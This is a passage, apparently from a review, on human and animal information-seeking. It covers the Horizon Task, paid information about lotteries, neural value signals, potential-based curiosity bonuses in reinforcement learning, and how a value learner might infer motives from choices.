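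One way to avoid this is to keep the number of plays the same and change whether a person has to choose an option to learn about it. Suppose the player in the two-machine game has two plays left, and someone will tell them after the first play what the unknown machine does, whichever machine they choose. Their best choice is to take the certain 0.6 and use the news on the second play, for a total of 1.4. Trying the unknown machine first still gives 1.3, so exploring again loses 0.1, while anything else that attracts them to the machine remains.

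Rich and Gureckis (2018), in *Exploratory choice reflects the future value of information*, varied this link between choosing and learning. They say earlier evidence conflicted on whether people consider the future when they explore, and they conclude from their own experiments that people do. Because their method differs from the Horizon Task's, the agreement between the two is better evidence than a direct replication would be.

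### Later work with the Horizon Task

Other researchers have asked whether the task's two measures capture different things. *A causal role for right frontopolar cortex in directed, but not random* reports that magnetic stimulation of an area at the front of the brain affected how much people aimed for the less-known machine, but not how randomly they chose. According to *Temporal discounting correlates with directed exploration but not with random exploration*, people who give more weight to later rewards tend to do more directed exploration, as we would expect if they explore for the sake of later choices.

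*Model-based exploration is measurable across tasks but not linked to personality* (2025) tested 236 people on three games of this type, including the Horizon Task, and 175 of them played again six weeks later. It concluded that researchers can measure a person's exploration across different games if they model the choices, but that these measurements are not linked to scores on personality or psychiatric questionnaires. Such questionnaires therefore seem a poor way to tell who will explore.

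Rats also chose less-known options in a version of the task that they played by running to different places, but the number of choices ahead changed their behaviour in the opposite direction from people's. A preference for less-known options is therefore weak evidence of planning unless it grows with the number of choices ahead.

People also sometimes avoid the unknown when learning about it would help them. *Human exploration strategically balances approaching and avoiding uncertainty* describes people doing both in the same task. Its explanation is that seeking out the most uncertain option takes a lot of mental effort, and that people with limited memory and time may save some of that effort by avoiding uncertainty when the choice is hard. If so, a person who passes over an unfamiliar option may want to know about it as much as anyone, but find learning about it too much effort.

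### Useful information for sale

The Horizon Task separates exploring for later use from other motives by removing the opportunity to use the information later. Another approach is to let several motives influence the same choice and test which model best predicts what people do. Kobayashi and Hsu (2019) took this approach in *Common neural code for reward and information value*, selling people information about a lottery they were free to play or decline.

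Each lottery offered one gain and one loss, such as winning $9 or losing $6, which were equally likely at first. Participants said whether they would accept the lottery. They then learned that they could buy information showing which outcome was more likely, which would raise that outcome's probability to two thirds, five sixths or certainty. Finally, they saw the price, for example $2, and decided whether to buy. They made these decisions in a brain scanner. Afterwards, they received any information they had bought and could change their minds about the lottery.

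This information is useful if it can change whether someone accepts the lottery. The $9 lottery is worth $1.50 on average, so someone who cares only about average winnings accepts it. If they can learn the result for certain first, they play only when they would win, which is worth $4.50 on average, so the information is worth $3. The table gives the same calculation for the weaker kinds of information, and for a lottery that pays $12 or loses $1.

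| Chance of the likelier result | Uncertainty removed | Value for +$9 or −$6 | Value for +$12 or −$1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two thirds | 0.08 bits | $0.50 | $0 |
| Five sixths | 0.35 bits | $1.75 | $0 |
| Certain | 1 bit | $3.00 | $0.50 |

The information removes the same amount of uncertainty from both lotteries, but its value differs greatly between them. The $12 lottery is such a good bet that people would refuse it only if they knew for certain they would lose. A model that adds a fixed bonus for information, or a bonus for each bit, would predict the same purchases for both lotteries.

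People's purchases depended mostly on how useful the information was. A model based on usefulness fitted their choices far better than one based on a fixed bonus or a bonus per bit. The rank correlation between its predictions and how often people bought the information was 0.62. But when the lottery had a high average payoff, people bought more information than its usefulness justified. When Kobayashi and Hsu added anticipatory utility to the model, the correlation rose to 0.87. Adding either bonus did not improve the fit.

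This is good evidence that people respond to how useful information is, and that another motive, which depends on the prizes, raises the price they will pay. It is weaker evidence that this other motive is a feeling. The model uses the Kreps–Porteus formula, which doesn't explain why people would have a preference about information. The information also came after the scan, along with the chance to revise the decision, so it isn't clear how much waiting was left to enjoy. Kobayashi and Hsu add that they could not measure dread reliably, because participants could turn down any lottery that looked bad.

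### Two accounts of the brain

Kobayashi and Hsu also asked whether the brain represents the value of information in the same way as the value of a lottery. They trained a computer program to predict how much a lottery was worth to a person from activity patterns in the striatum, a region deep in the brain that responds to rewards. Although it was trained only on lotteries, the program could also predict how much information was worth to them. Programs trained on the value of information could also predict the value of lotteries, using activity in either the striatum or the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low at the front of the brain.

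This could have happened because better lotteries tend to make information more valuable, as the two values had a correlation of 0.62. But the striatum result held after the researchers controlled for the lottery's value. They conclude that people value information and money on a common scale, though they note that each point in a scan covers a great many neurons, so a single point could contain separate groups of neurons for information and for money.

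Cogliati Dezza and colleagues reached what sounds like the opposite conclusion, that the brain has separate value systems for reward and information. Twenty people played 128 games with the three decks of cards. The computer chose the first six cards, and in some games it took four from one deck, two from another and none from the third. Players then had one to six free choices, without knowing how many. In the uneven games, they chose the least familiar deck 65% of the time.

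The researchers modeled the choices by subtracting a penalty from each deck's expected payoff. The penalty grows as the player sees more cards from that deck, so it favors less-seen decks, as an information bonus would. For each choice, the model gave separate values for reward and information, which the researchers compared with brain activity.

After the researchers removed the overlap between reward and information described earlier, the ventromedial prefrontal cortex tracked only reward, the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, higher up and further back, tracked only information, and the striatum tracked both. Before this correction, both cortical regions had seemed to respond to reward and information. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex was more active when the chosen deck had a higher expected payoff and less active when it offered more information, and the cingulate region did the reverse.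 The overlap could explain this pattern, since the decks that offered the most information often had lower expected payoffs.

The researchers also used the simplified planning calculation described earlier to estimate how useful each choice would be for later ones. Activity in the ventromedial prefrontal cortex increased with this estimate, while activity in the cingulate region decreased.

| Region | Kobayashi and Hsu | Cogliati Dezza and colleagues |
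|---|---|---|
| Ventromedial prefrontal cortex | Value of information, in a code shared with lotteries | Reward and usefulness of information, but not lack of familiarity |
| Dorsal anterior cingulate cortex | Not among the regions that tracked the value of information | Lack of familiarity, with less activity when information was more useful |
| Striatum | Value of information, in a code shared with lotteries | Reward and information combined |

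The findings conflict much less than the conclusions. What Kobayashi and Hsu call the value of information is mostly the extra money it would bring, so a region that tracks money would be expected to track it too. Cogliati Dezza and colleagues found the same for usefulness and cite the earlier result as agreeing with theirs. The separate system they report tracks how little a person knows about an option, whatever the knowledge would be worth. This fits the monkey recordings of Bromberg-Martin and colleagues, in which information and juice were partly separate in the pallidum and combined in the habenula.

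The two studies may still disagree about information that people want for reasons other than its use. Kobayashi and Hsu's shared signal includes the part of information's value that they attribute to anticipation, whereas Cogliati Dezza and colleagues found only the cingulate region tracking information beyond its usefulness. But what Kobayashi and Hsu measured grows with the prizes, while what Cogliati Dezza and colleagues measured grows with unfamiliarity, so these could well be different motives with different signals in the brain.

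The claim of separate systems also rests on a statistical step that assigns all the overlap between reward and information to whichever the researchers enter first. A region that responded only to what the two have in common would then seem to respond to neither. With only 20 people, the analysis might also miss a weak response to one of them in a region that tracks both.

The two experiments differ more sharply in what people did. In the card game, once the researchers had allowed for unfamiliarity, players were less likely to choose a deck they had never tried when its calculated usefulness was higher. Players may still have considered usefulness. They didn't know how many choices they had left, and the researchers acknowledge that their calculation may not match what any player believed.

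The difficulty of the calculation may also explain the difference. Kobayashi and Hsu's participants could see the prizes, the odds and the price, and had to think only one step ahead. The card players had to think through up to six choices while still learning the payoffs. Kobayashi and Hsu suggest that people may rely on other motives, such as novelty or surprise, when the value of information is too hard to work out.

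## The case that curiosity is a rule of thumb for exploring

Kobayashi and Hsu's suggestion belongs to a wider argument about why people pay for information they cannot use. The argument has four steps.

1. The information people look for in ordinary life is often useful later, in ways they cannot foresee.
2. Working out exactly how useful a given piece of information will be is usually too hard.
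3. A creature that simply finds learning rewarding will therefore do better over its life than one that looks for information only when it can see the use.
4. So people who pay to learn the result of a lottery they cannot affect are following a good rule in a case where it doesn't help.

On this account, someone who pays to learn a lottery result early is following a habit that is usually useful but doesn't help here, like someone who looks both ways before crossing a street that is closed to traffic.

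### Whether curiosity follows usefulness

If curiosity guides people to useful information, they should be more curious about things they are likely to need. Dubey and Griffiths (2017) tested this in *A rational analysis of curiosity*, using the theory described earlier, in which the value of learning more about something is the chance of needing it multiplied by how much another look would add.

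In one experiment, 298 people read 40 trivia questions and rated how confident they were of each answer and how curious they were about it. In a second round, they could reveal any answer by waiting 10 seconds. They then took a quiz on ten of the 40 questions, which paid 8 cents for each correct answer. One group knew that the quiz was more likely to include questions they had felt confident about, while the other knew that every question was equally likely to appear.

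In the second group, each question had a one-in-four chance of appearing, so learning an answer was worth 2 cents multiplied by the chance of otherwise getting it wrong. That is 1.8 cents for a question the person was 10% sure of, and 0.2 cents for one they were 90% sure of. They should therefore have revealed the answers they were least sure of. If the chance of appearing instead rises in proportion to confidence, learning an answer is worth most at 50% confidence, because people are less likely to need the answers they are less sure of and more likely to know the others already.

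Both groups did roughly what the theory predicts. The first group mostly revealed answers they were moderately confident about, and the second revealed fewer answers as their confidence rose. These results come from the 220 people who remained after Dubey and Griffiths excluded anyone who had revealed fewer than 3 answers or more than 37.

The experiment shows that people can search for useful information when someone tells them what will be useful. It is weaker evidence about curiosity, because the quiz rewarded people for knowing the answers. The curiosity ratings came from the first round, where both groups showed the usual upside-down U that many theories predict.

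*Rational Curiosity and Information-Seeking in the COVID-19 Pandemic*, by Abir, Marvin and colleagues, describes a study from Daphna Shohamy's laboratory at Columbia University that included no quiz. Between March and May 2020, 5,376 Americans read questions about the coronavirus, along with trivia and household tips. They could skip each question or wait 4 to 16 seconds for the answer. Skipping didn't shorten the task, so by waiting they gave up only the chance to see other questions in that time. They then rated how useful the answers to some new questions would be, and the researchers combined these ratings into a usefulness score for each question. Because the questions they rated were new to them, participants weren't justifying their own earlier decisions to wait.

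People were more willing to wait for useful answers. When a question was one standard deviation more useful, the odds of waiting for its answer were about 1.9 times as high. Each extra second of waiting reduced the odds by about 7%. A week later, people remembered the useful answers better. This is good evidence that everyday curiosity and usefulness go together, though a question may also seem useful because it is interesting.

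This is a problem for the rule-of-thumb argument, because the more closely curiosity follows usefulness, the less reason people have to pay to learn a lottery's result. The argument works only if curiosity follows usefulness loosely, and another of the study's findings suggests that it does. People who were more worried about the pandemic were especially willing to wait for answers about the virus, but they were also more willing to wait for answers to unrelated questions, such as which state has the zip code 12345.

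Abir and colleagues suggest that when some information becomes more useful to people, they come to rate information in general as more useful too. Relying on a general estimate is easier than judging each question separately, but it isn't strictly rational. They attributed about 69% of the general effect of worry to higher usefulness ratings, but the estimate ranged from 5% to 151%, so it is weak evidence about the mechanism. General anxiety had the opposite effect, making people less willing to wait for any answer.

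### Why a limited learner might need a push

The second step is plausible in ordinary life. Even the small card game described earlier was too complicated to solve exactly, and outside the laboratory nobody can list all the situations in which a fact might matter. Dubey and Griffiths' theory reduces these situations to a single chance of needing the fact, but a person still has to estimate that chance.

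For the third step, suppose a creature considers only the next play. In the earlier game with two machines, it always takes the certain 0.6, because the unknown machine averages 0.5. Now give it a built-in reward of 0.2 for trying anything new. It will try the unknown machine once in every game, which loses 0.1 if the game has one play and gains 0.9 if it has six. If a share $q$ of its games have six plays and the rest have one, its average gain per game is

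$$0.9\,q-0.1\,(1-q)=q-0.1$$

The built-in reward therefore helps if more than one game in ten is long. In the short games the creature gives up 0.1 for information it cannot use, as people do according to the rule-of-thumb argument.

A creature that could plan ahead would be worse off with this reward. It would try the unknown machine in the long games anyway, and the reward would make it lose 0.1 in the short ones. So the best built-in reward depends on both the creature and its surroundings.

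Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) reached a similar conclusion when they asked which reward would give a creature the highest expected evolutionary fitness across the environments it might face. According to the summary in *BAMDP Shaping* (Lidayan, Dennis and Russell, 2024), the best reward depends on what those environments have in common and on the properties of the learner.

Lidayan and colleagues also explain why many learning programs need such a reward. These programs choose as if their present beliefs will never change. In one example, a caterpillar hatches on a weed it can eat, and there is a 10% chance that a nearby bush has better food. If the bush is empty, the caterpillar can come back. A program that ignores its own future learning assumes it would stay in the empty bush, so it undervalues the trip. A reward for finding things out can correct this.

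So the third step holds for some learners in some environments. Whether it holds for people depends on things that are very hard to measure, such as how often the information available to our ancestors was useful.

### When a bonus cannot change the best choice

A built-in reward for learning can also do harm, by keeping a learner exploring when it should settle. Lidayan and colleagues worked out which bonuses can never do this. They treat learning as one long decision problem, in which the learner's position includes everything it has seen and done so far. Each such history $h$ has a score $\phi(h)$, which might be the number of different machines the learner has tried. A potential-based bonus is the discounted new score minus the old one:

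$$F_t=\gamma\,\phi(h_{t+1})-\phi(h_t)$$

As before, a reward loses value by a factor $\gamma$ with each step of delay. When we add up the discounted bonuses, every score after the first appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\phi(h_{t+1})-\phi(h_t)\big]=-\phi(h_0)$$

This works as long as the scores are bounded. The first score is the same whatever the learner does, so every way of learning earns the same total bonus, and the best one without the bonus is still the best with it.

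For example, suppose $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the score is the number of new machines tried. A player who tries one new machine at the start immediately gets a bonus of 0.9. On every later step the score stays at 1, so the bonus is 0.9 minus 1, or −0.1. The discounted total of these later losses is 0.9, so they gradually cancel the first bonus.

Lidayan and colleagues also prove the converse. If a bonus is not potential-based, in some situation it favours one action over another by an amount $\Delta$ that no score can account for. One can then construct a problem in which the other action yields $\Delta/2$ more real reward, and a learner who counts the bonus will choose wrongly. A bonus therefore leaves the best way of learning unchanged in every problem if and only if it is potential-based, though other bonuses may do no harm in particular problems.

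A potential-based bonus can still change what a limited learner does. A player who considers only the next step counts the 0.9 but not the later deductions, so the bonus leads them to explore. The bonus can also mislead them, but Lidayan and colleagues show that the possible loss shrinks as the learner plans further ahead.

The theorem makes it harder to explain why people pay for useless news, because a potential-based reward would never make a perfect planner pay for it. People who pay must be poor planners or have some other kind of reward. The Melbourne lotteries required very little planning, so another kind of reward seems more likely.

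Lidayan and colleagues tested the theorem on games with two machines, one paying out 90% of the time and the other 10%. They trained a small neural network over many games to win more. It had ten plays in each game and was not told which machine was which. They added a bonus based on how many times the network had played the machine that paid out first.

When the bonus was potential-based, the network improved faster and still ended up playing as well as possible. When the network received the count directly as a reward, it stuck too closely to the first machine that paid and never played as well as it could have. Staying at first makes sense, because a first win makes it 90% likely that the machine is the better one. But if the worse machine happened to pay first, the network kept playing it whatever happened next.

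That bonus rewards staying with a familiar machine, so the experiment tests the theorem but provides little evidence about curiosity. Another of their experiments, with 100 levers of which only one gave a reward, is more relevant. A program with a potential-based bonus for the number of different levers tried explored more than one without it, then settled on the rewarding lever. A program that earned a bonus for variety in its last ten pulls kept going back to the useless levers.

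### The noisy television

A curiosity reward that isn't potential-based can go badly wrong. In 2018, Burda and colleagues reported that a program rewarded for unpredictable observations would get stuck in front of a noisy television like the one described earlier.

Lidayan and colleagues reproduced this in a corridor with eight positions. The program started at one end, and the only real reward was at the other. An action near the start moved it at random between two positions, which represented watching a noisy television. The program learned to predict the result of each move and received a curiosity reward that grew with the size of its errors.

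The program could predict an ordinary move correctly after trying it once, so the curiosity reward for that move soon disappeared. But its predictions about the television were wrong half the time however long it watched, so that reward never ran out. When the curiosity reward was large enough, the program reliably ended up watching the television and collected almost none of the real reward.

The proposed solution is to reward the program's best accuracy so far on a fixed set of moves, in potential-based form. Watching the television cannot keep raising this accuracy, so the program eventually has no reason to stay. The program also gets a second potential-based bonus for being in an unfamiliar position, which it loses when it moves somewhere familiar.

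Other rules have their own weaknesses. A learner that seeks unfamiliar images would eventually lose interest in a television with a few channels, but not in one that keeps showing new images. A learner that seeks information of any kind may spend its time on things that never help it.

Some animals seem to avoid the simplest version of this trap. In *Intrinsic recreation of moderately uncertain events in macaques* (2026), Iki, Iwaoki and colleagues let Japanese macaques press buttons that made a puppet appear from behind a hedge on a screen. The monkeys received no food for playing. With one button the puppet appeared in nearly the same place every time, with another it appeared around a spot that moved every five presses, and with a third it appeared at random places.

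The monkeys tended to choose the moderately unpredictable button. They chose it over the predictable button 57% of the time and over the random button 60% of the time, compared with 48% and 46% when the buttons produced only sounds and no puppet. The analysis included only eight monkeys in the first comparison and five in the second, and the 57% was not reliably above half. The evidence is modest, but it counts against the idea that these monkeys simply seek surprise, because they would then have preferred the random button.

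### An alarm that may never ring

Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett (2026), in *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?*, asked whether learners that maximise a curiosity reward choose the most informative action available. In their main example, a machine's alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never.

When the machine starts, the user must permanently choose one of two modes. Inspection mode immediately shows whether the alarm will ever ring, and then the display goes blank. Play mode keeps the display on and shows random digits and colours when the user presses the buttons, but it never shows whether the alarm will ring. In either mode, the user notices the alarm if it rings.

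Inspection is strictly more informative than playing. Someone who inspects knows the rule behind the display, so they can toss coins to produce digits and colours like those a player would see, and they also learn when the alarm rings. A player cannot always work out what inspection would reveal. However long the alarm has been silent, it might still ring later, so the player may have to guess.

| Curiosity reward | What it pays for | Choice that earns the most |
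|---|---|---|
| Rarity | Seeing things the learner has seldom seen | Play, if the score covers at least 64 steps |
| Surprise | Seeing things the learner could not predict | Play |
| Empowerment | Being able to influence what the learner sees | Play |
| Information gain | Becoming less uncertain about the alarm | Inspection, if later gains count for less |

The display makes play attractive to the first three kinds of learner because it keeps producing varied, unpredictable results that respond to the buttons, even though there is nothing left to learn about how it works.

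Information gain does better, but only if the learner prefers to learn sooner. Viteri and colleagues assume a 50% chance that the alarm never rings, a 25% chance that it rings at the first opportunity, a 12.5% chance that it rings at the second, and so on. The total uncertainty is 2 bits. Inspection removes 1 bit at once and playing removes uncertainty more slowly, but the learner eventually receives 2 bits on average either way. A learner that adds up the bits without discounting later ones is therefore indifferent between the two modes.

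On average, then, skipping the inspection causes a delay. After ten silent opportunities, a player can be 99.9% sure that the alarm will never ring. Viteri and colleagues require a learner to do well in every possible case, including one where the alarm has an extremely long delay. That is a stricter test than an animal would normally need to pass.

Another of their examples doesn't depend on such unlikely cases. One option reveals four unknown bits at once, and the other reveals three one at a time and never reveals the fourth. A learner whose reward is the total change in its probabilities earns 1.875 from the first option. It earns 3 from the second, because each step changes its probabilities again, so it prefers the option that teaches it less. Information gain is 4 bits for the first option and 3 for the second, so a learner rewarded for it would prefer the first.

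Viteri and colleagues prove that total information gain always favours a strictly more informative way of acting when there are finitely many possible worlds and the learner gives each some probability. They also construct a score that does so in every case, but show that no program can calculate such a score in general. Even an ideal measure of exploration can therefore be impossible to compute, which supports the second step of the argument. Viteri and colleagues say AI assistants helped with the proofs, but the alarm example is simple enough to check by hand.

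These failures are a reason to be careful about the third step, because a creature that finds learning rewarding may do well or badly depending on how its reward measures learning. But the failures concern learners that maximise a curiosity reward perfectly and want nothing else. Most animals would eventually leave a television because of hunger or boredom.

### Birds that prefer to know

Animals also choose information they cannot use. Ajuwon, Monteiro and colleagues (2024), in *To know or not to know?*, review experiments in which an animal chooses between two options that may deliver food after a short delay. One option immediately signals whether food is coming, and the other leaves the animal uncertain. Pigeons and starlings prefer the informative option even when it delivers only a fifth as much food.

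Vasconcelos and colleagues explain this with a foraging model they developed for starlings. In the wild, a bird that learns no food is coming can look elsewhere, so it loses almost no time. Suppose food takes 10 seconds to arrive. With an uninformative option that gives food half the time, a bird waits 20 seconds on average for each item. With an informative option, it waits only when it learns food is coming, so it waits 10 seconds for each item, however rarely the option gives food. If birds judge options this way, they will not be put off when the informative option gives food less often. In the laboratory they cannot use the time they would have saved, so preferring the informative option gets them less food.

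This is the rule-of-thumb argument applied to birds. It explains the strangest part of their behaviour, that their choices depend so little on how much they give up for the information. But the original model could not explain why rats stop choosing the informative option when they have to give up a lot for it. Later work with pigeons extended the model to cover such differences between species.

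The model is also hard to reconcile with a 1974 experiment by Kendall, described in *Subjective functions* (Gershman, 2025). Pigeons could choose a white light that always led to food, or an option that showed a green or red light and led to food half the time. They preferred the second option, but only when the light's color indicated whether food was coming. If the birds counted only the time they spent waiting for food, the second option would be at best as good as the first, so the model does not explain why they preferred it.

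Gershman suggests that animals and people pursue outcomes that turn out better than they expected. If pigeons underestimate the value of the food to come, good news will be better than they expected, so they should seek it. People who are too optimistic should avoid news, and people at risk of Huntington's disease do tend to underestimate their risk and avoid the test. Gershman proposes that pigeons underestimate delayed rewards because they are harder to judge, which fits the finding that pigeons seek news most often when delays are long. This explanation of what pigeons expect is still a hypothesis.

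The signal for food may also become attractive because food follows it. This would explain why pigeons don't seem to seek signals that announce only bad news, as they should if they followed a rule for reducing uncertainty. But rats chose the informative option even when no obvious signal announced the food, so conditioning probably doesn't fully explain their choice. Goldfish learned how the options worked but showed no preference for information. Ajuwon and colleagues also discuss whether animals use the signals to prepare for food, by salivating or moving closer for example, but doubt that this is worth the large losses some animals accept.

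### Paying when the answer cannot matter

The rule-of-thumb argument explains several of the human results surprisingly well. In ordinary life, early news leaves more time to act, so a rule for exploring should make people want news sooner even when the total information is the same. News also tends to be more useful when more is at stake, which fits the finding that people accepted more pain to learn results when the gap between the prizes was wider. People usually learn more from the results of their own choices, which could explain why they bid more to see the result of a roulette wheel they had picked themselves.

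One objection is that people keep paying after the researchers tell them the result is already fixed. The exact value of information may be hard to compute in general, but in such a lottery it is plainly zero.

A defender of the rule could reply that it works through a feeling, and that feelings don't disappear when a person learns they don't apply. People on a glass floor high above the ground may be frightened even if they know it is safe. This is plausible, but it means experiments can no longer test the argument by telling people the facts, so its supporters need other predictions.

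Ajuwon and colleagues suggest a test of this kind. If a preference for information exists because it helps an animal solve problems later, young animals should show it more strongly than older ones, since they have more to learn and more time to use what they learn. But researchers know almost nothing about how the preference changes over an animal's life. Another test would be to raise animals in surroundings where signals are rarely useful and see whether they become less willing to give something up for them.

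Anticipation explains some of the other results better. Bad news is often at least as useful as good news, because it warns people of something they might avoid, so a rule for exploring gives them no reason to prefer news about gains. But van Lieshout and colleagues found that people were more curious about gains than losses. Masatlioglu and colleagues found that some people would refuse the full answer but accept a clue that could confirm only a win. And people who refuse the test for Huntington's disease turn down information that could help them plan their lives, whereas a rule that favours learning would lead them to seek information they cannot use.

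The rule of thumb could still explain the part of information seeking that increases with uncertainty for both gains and losses, and hope and dread could explain much of the rest. Even if evolution made people curious because information is often useful, they may now want information for its own sake, just as they may like chocolate for its taste even though a liking for sugar once helped their ancestors survive.

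## What a value learner can infer from information-seeking choices

When someone pays to know something, what a value learner infers depends on which motives its models of choice allow for.

### Four models of the same payment

The four models below all use the Boltzmann choice model and differ in what makes an option better.

The money-only model counts the payoff an option brings by itself. In the Melbourne card lottery, people paid the price $c$ only after a win, so the informative set cost $c/2$ on average, and the chance of choosing it is

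$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta c/2}}$$

The planning model also counts what a person can earn later by using what they learn. In *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of how economists and computer scientists infer preferences from choices, Rawat and Rust (2026) point out that a model of people who learn as they go has to include their changing beliefs. For example, a player who has just lost on an unknown machine has the same machines to choose from as before, but may now prefer a different one. In the card lottery, the news can't improve any later choice, so the planning model predicts the same choices as the money-only model.

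The fixed-bonus model adds the same amount, $A$ cents, to any option that provides information:

$$P=\frac{1}{1+e^{-\beta(A-c/2)}}$$

The belief-reward model adds a reward that depends on what the person believes. Computer scientists write this as a ρ-POMDP. A POMDP, or partially observable Markov decision process, is a decision problem in which the person cannot see the true state of the world and has to act on a belief $b$, which gives each possible state a probability. The expected reward for an action $a$ is then an average over the states:

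$$r(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,r(s,a)$$

In an ordinary POMDP, the expected reward $r(b,a)$ is linear in the belief $b$, so news that changes no action leaves it the same on average. An ordinary POMDP therefore can't represent a wish for useless information. A ρ-POMDP can, because it replaces $r(b,a)$ with a function $\rho(b,a)$ that can have any shape.

Thomas, Hutin and Buffet (2021), in *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning*, credit the idea to Araya-López and colleagues. Their example is a system that monitors a museum and earns a reward whenever it is sure enough where a particular visitor is. Early methods needed $\rho$ to bend upwards everywhere, which suits a person who always likes news. The method Thomas and colleagues developed does not restrict $\rho$ in this way. This is useful for modelling people, because some of the Michigan participants refused the full answer but accepted a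 positively skewed clue, and only a curve that bends both ways can describe those choices.

Suppose that in the card lottery, each bit of uncertainty remaining after a card costs the person $m$ cents. With the random set, one bit remains after each of the five cards, for a total of 5 bits. With the informative set, the average uncertainty after each card is 0.90, 0.77, 0.61, 0.38 and 0 bits, for a total of about 2.65. The informative set is therefore worth about $2.35m$ cents more. If $m$ is 0.34, that is 0.8 cents, and the model makes the same predictions as a fixed bonus of 0.8 cents.

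### Free information as a test for noise

Participants in the first Melbourne experiment chose the informative set in 44% of rounds. The table shows two imaginary people who would both choose it at that rate.

| Price of the informative set | Money only, $\beta=0.2$ | Fixed bonus of 0.8 cents, $\beta=1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Free | 50% | 69% |
| 1 cent | 48% | 57% |
| 3 cents | 43% | 33% |
| 5 cents | 38% | 15% |
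| Average | 44% | 44% |

The person in the money-only column is careless enough to turn down a free 5 cents about a quarter of the time. But a learner given only the overall share, or only the rounds with a price, could attribute all their purchases to carelessness, because random choices can look like willingness to pay.

The money-only model can't reproduce a clear preference for free information. When $c$ is 0, the exponent in its formula is 0 whatever the value of $\beta$, so the model always gives a probability of one half for choosing the information. People in Melbourne took the free information far more than half the time.

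Rawat and Rust describe two ways to interpret the noise. Some computer scientists treat it as error, or as a liking for varied choices. Economists usually assume that the person has reasons the observer can't see, such as a sore finger that makes one key unpleasant to press. Both interpretations lead to the same formula, and under both, people should choose free information half the time unless the hidden reasons favour it on average.

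A person might choose the informative set of cards because they like its label or position. Suppose someone chooses whatever is on the left 80% of the time when the payoffs are equal. If the informative set is always on the left, they will seem to want information. If it is on each side in half the rounds, they will choose it 80% of the time when it is on the left and 20% when it is on the right, or half the time overall. So the test works only if the experimenter balances the labels and positions of the two sets.

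The test also doesn't need much data. Each person had 28 rounds with free information. Taking it in 20 of them is about 14 times as likely for someone with the 0.8-cent bonus as for someone who cares only about money. But the learner couldn't tell from any number of rounds whether a person had a fixed bonus or a cost for each uncertain card.

This ambiguity can matter when the system acts on the person's behalf. In the alarm example from Viteri and colleagues, a learner with a bonus for rarity plays with the machine instead of inspecting it. If a system wrongly fitted this bonus to someone who wanted to know whether the alarm would ring, it would choose to play, which would never reveal the answer.

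### Mistaking exploration for taste

The opposite error is to ignore the future. In the game with two machines, a player with several plays left does well to try the unknown machine, even though it averages 0.5 and the known one pays 0.6. Suppose a learner assumes that players consider only the present play and choose without error. After seeing the player try the unknown machine once, it will conclude that the machine is worth at least 0.6 to them. It will wrongly infer either that the player believes the machine pays at least 60% of the time or that they enjoy playing it enough to make up the difference.

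More data of the same kind does not correct this. In a game of six plays, the player tries the unknown machine once and then plays it five more times if it paid. It pays on the first try in half of all games, so the player chooses it 3.5 times out of 6 on average. A learner that fits a single fixed value with $\beta=3$ would estimate the machine's value at about 0.71. If the system then chose for the player in games with one play, it would pick the unknown machine and lose an average of 0.1 per game.

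Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent*, give the everyday example of a service that recommends films to a user who is still finding out which films they like. The user may watch a range of genres before settling on thrillers. The researchers stress that the Boltzmann choice model "is not itself a model of learning or exploration". It describes someone who sometimes fails to pick the best option, and who would therefore keep choosing the other genres at the same rate forever.

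They then ask how much an observer can learn from seeing the choices, but not the rewards, of someone who is still learning. They consider two kinds of person. The first only does well in the long run, meaning that their average loss per choice, compared with always taking the best option, shrinks towards zero. If the observer always guesses that this person's latest choice is the best option, its total loss is at most slightly larger than the person's own. But no rule can reliably recover how much the person values the options. Someone who ends up eating at the same restaurant every night may like it slightly more than the others or a great deal more.

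The other kind of person chooses by the Boltzmann model, using estimates that get closer to the truth over time. If the observer knows $\beta$, it can then recover the values of all the options from how often the person chooses each one. This works because the person keeps choosing inferior options, but chooses the worst ones least often.

Neither guarantee identifies why a person explored early on. Someone who spent 30 of their first 900 evenings trying restaurants out of curiosity would lose so little on average that they would look like an efficient planner. A learner using the planning model can therefore miss curiosity, just as one using the money-only model can mistake planning for taste. Curiosity and planning lead to different predictions for the last play, when a planner has no reason to explore, but trying the unknown machine then lowers the expected reward by only 0.1. With $\beta=1$,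 the planning model predicts that a planner would try it by mistake 48% of the time, so a learner would need many last plays, or larger stakes, to detect curiosity.

### When no choice can separate the motives

Rawat and Rust call the general difficulty the identification problem. Choices reveal how much better one option is than another, taking the future into account:

$$\log\frac{P(a\mid s)}{P(a'\mid s)}=Q(s,a)-Q(s,a')$$

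Here $s$ is the situation and $Q(s,a)$ is the total value of choosing $a$ in it, measured in units of the noise. The observer wants to infer from these differences what the person finds rewarding, what they believe will happen, and how much they care about later rewards. Rawat and Rust count 11 unknown numbers in a problem with only two situations and two options, where the choices supply 2 numbers.

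An observer can always fit a person's choices perfectly by assuming that the person ignores the future and setting the reward for each option to the logarithm of how often they choose it. This amounts to assuming that people want whatever they do. The resulting model will predict their behaviour exactly while nothing changes, but it may fail as soon as something does.

The shaping theorem implies that some curiosity can't be detected from choices. Suppose Ann cares only about money, while Ben also enjoys reducing his uncertainty and values each bit of information at 3 cents, no matter when he gets it. If both are ideal planners, neither will pay for early news of a lottery result they will see anyway, so nobody watching them play could learn that Ben likes finding things out.

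If the lottery changes so that people who decline the news never hear the result, Ben will pay up to 3 cents and Ann will still pay nothing. Rawat and Rust make the more general point that two rewards can predict the same behaviour in one environment and different behaviour in another.

Beliefs cause a similar problem. The committed bettor from the coin example may pay 1 for a look because they value knowing, or because they think they might still be able to switch to the sure 6. The look is worth 2 to someone who can switch, so a bettor who thinks they have at least an even chance of being allowed to will pay 1 to win more money.

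An observer can infer a person's rewards from their choices if it already knows their beliefs, or their beliefs if it already knows their rewards. Rawat and Rust describe a 2025 paper on professional tennis that assumes servers want to win the game and infers what they believe about where to aim. Most methods instead assume that people's beliefs match the true probabilities, and infer their rewards. A learner that makes this assumption will interpret every misunderstanding about a lottery as a wish for information.

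### Active inference as a belief reward

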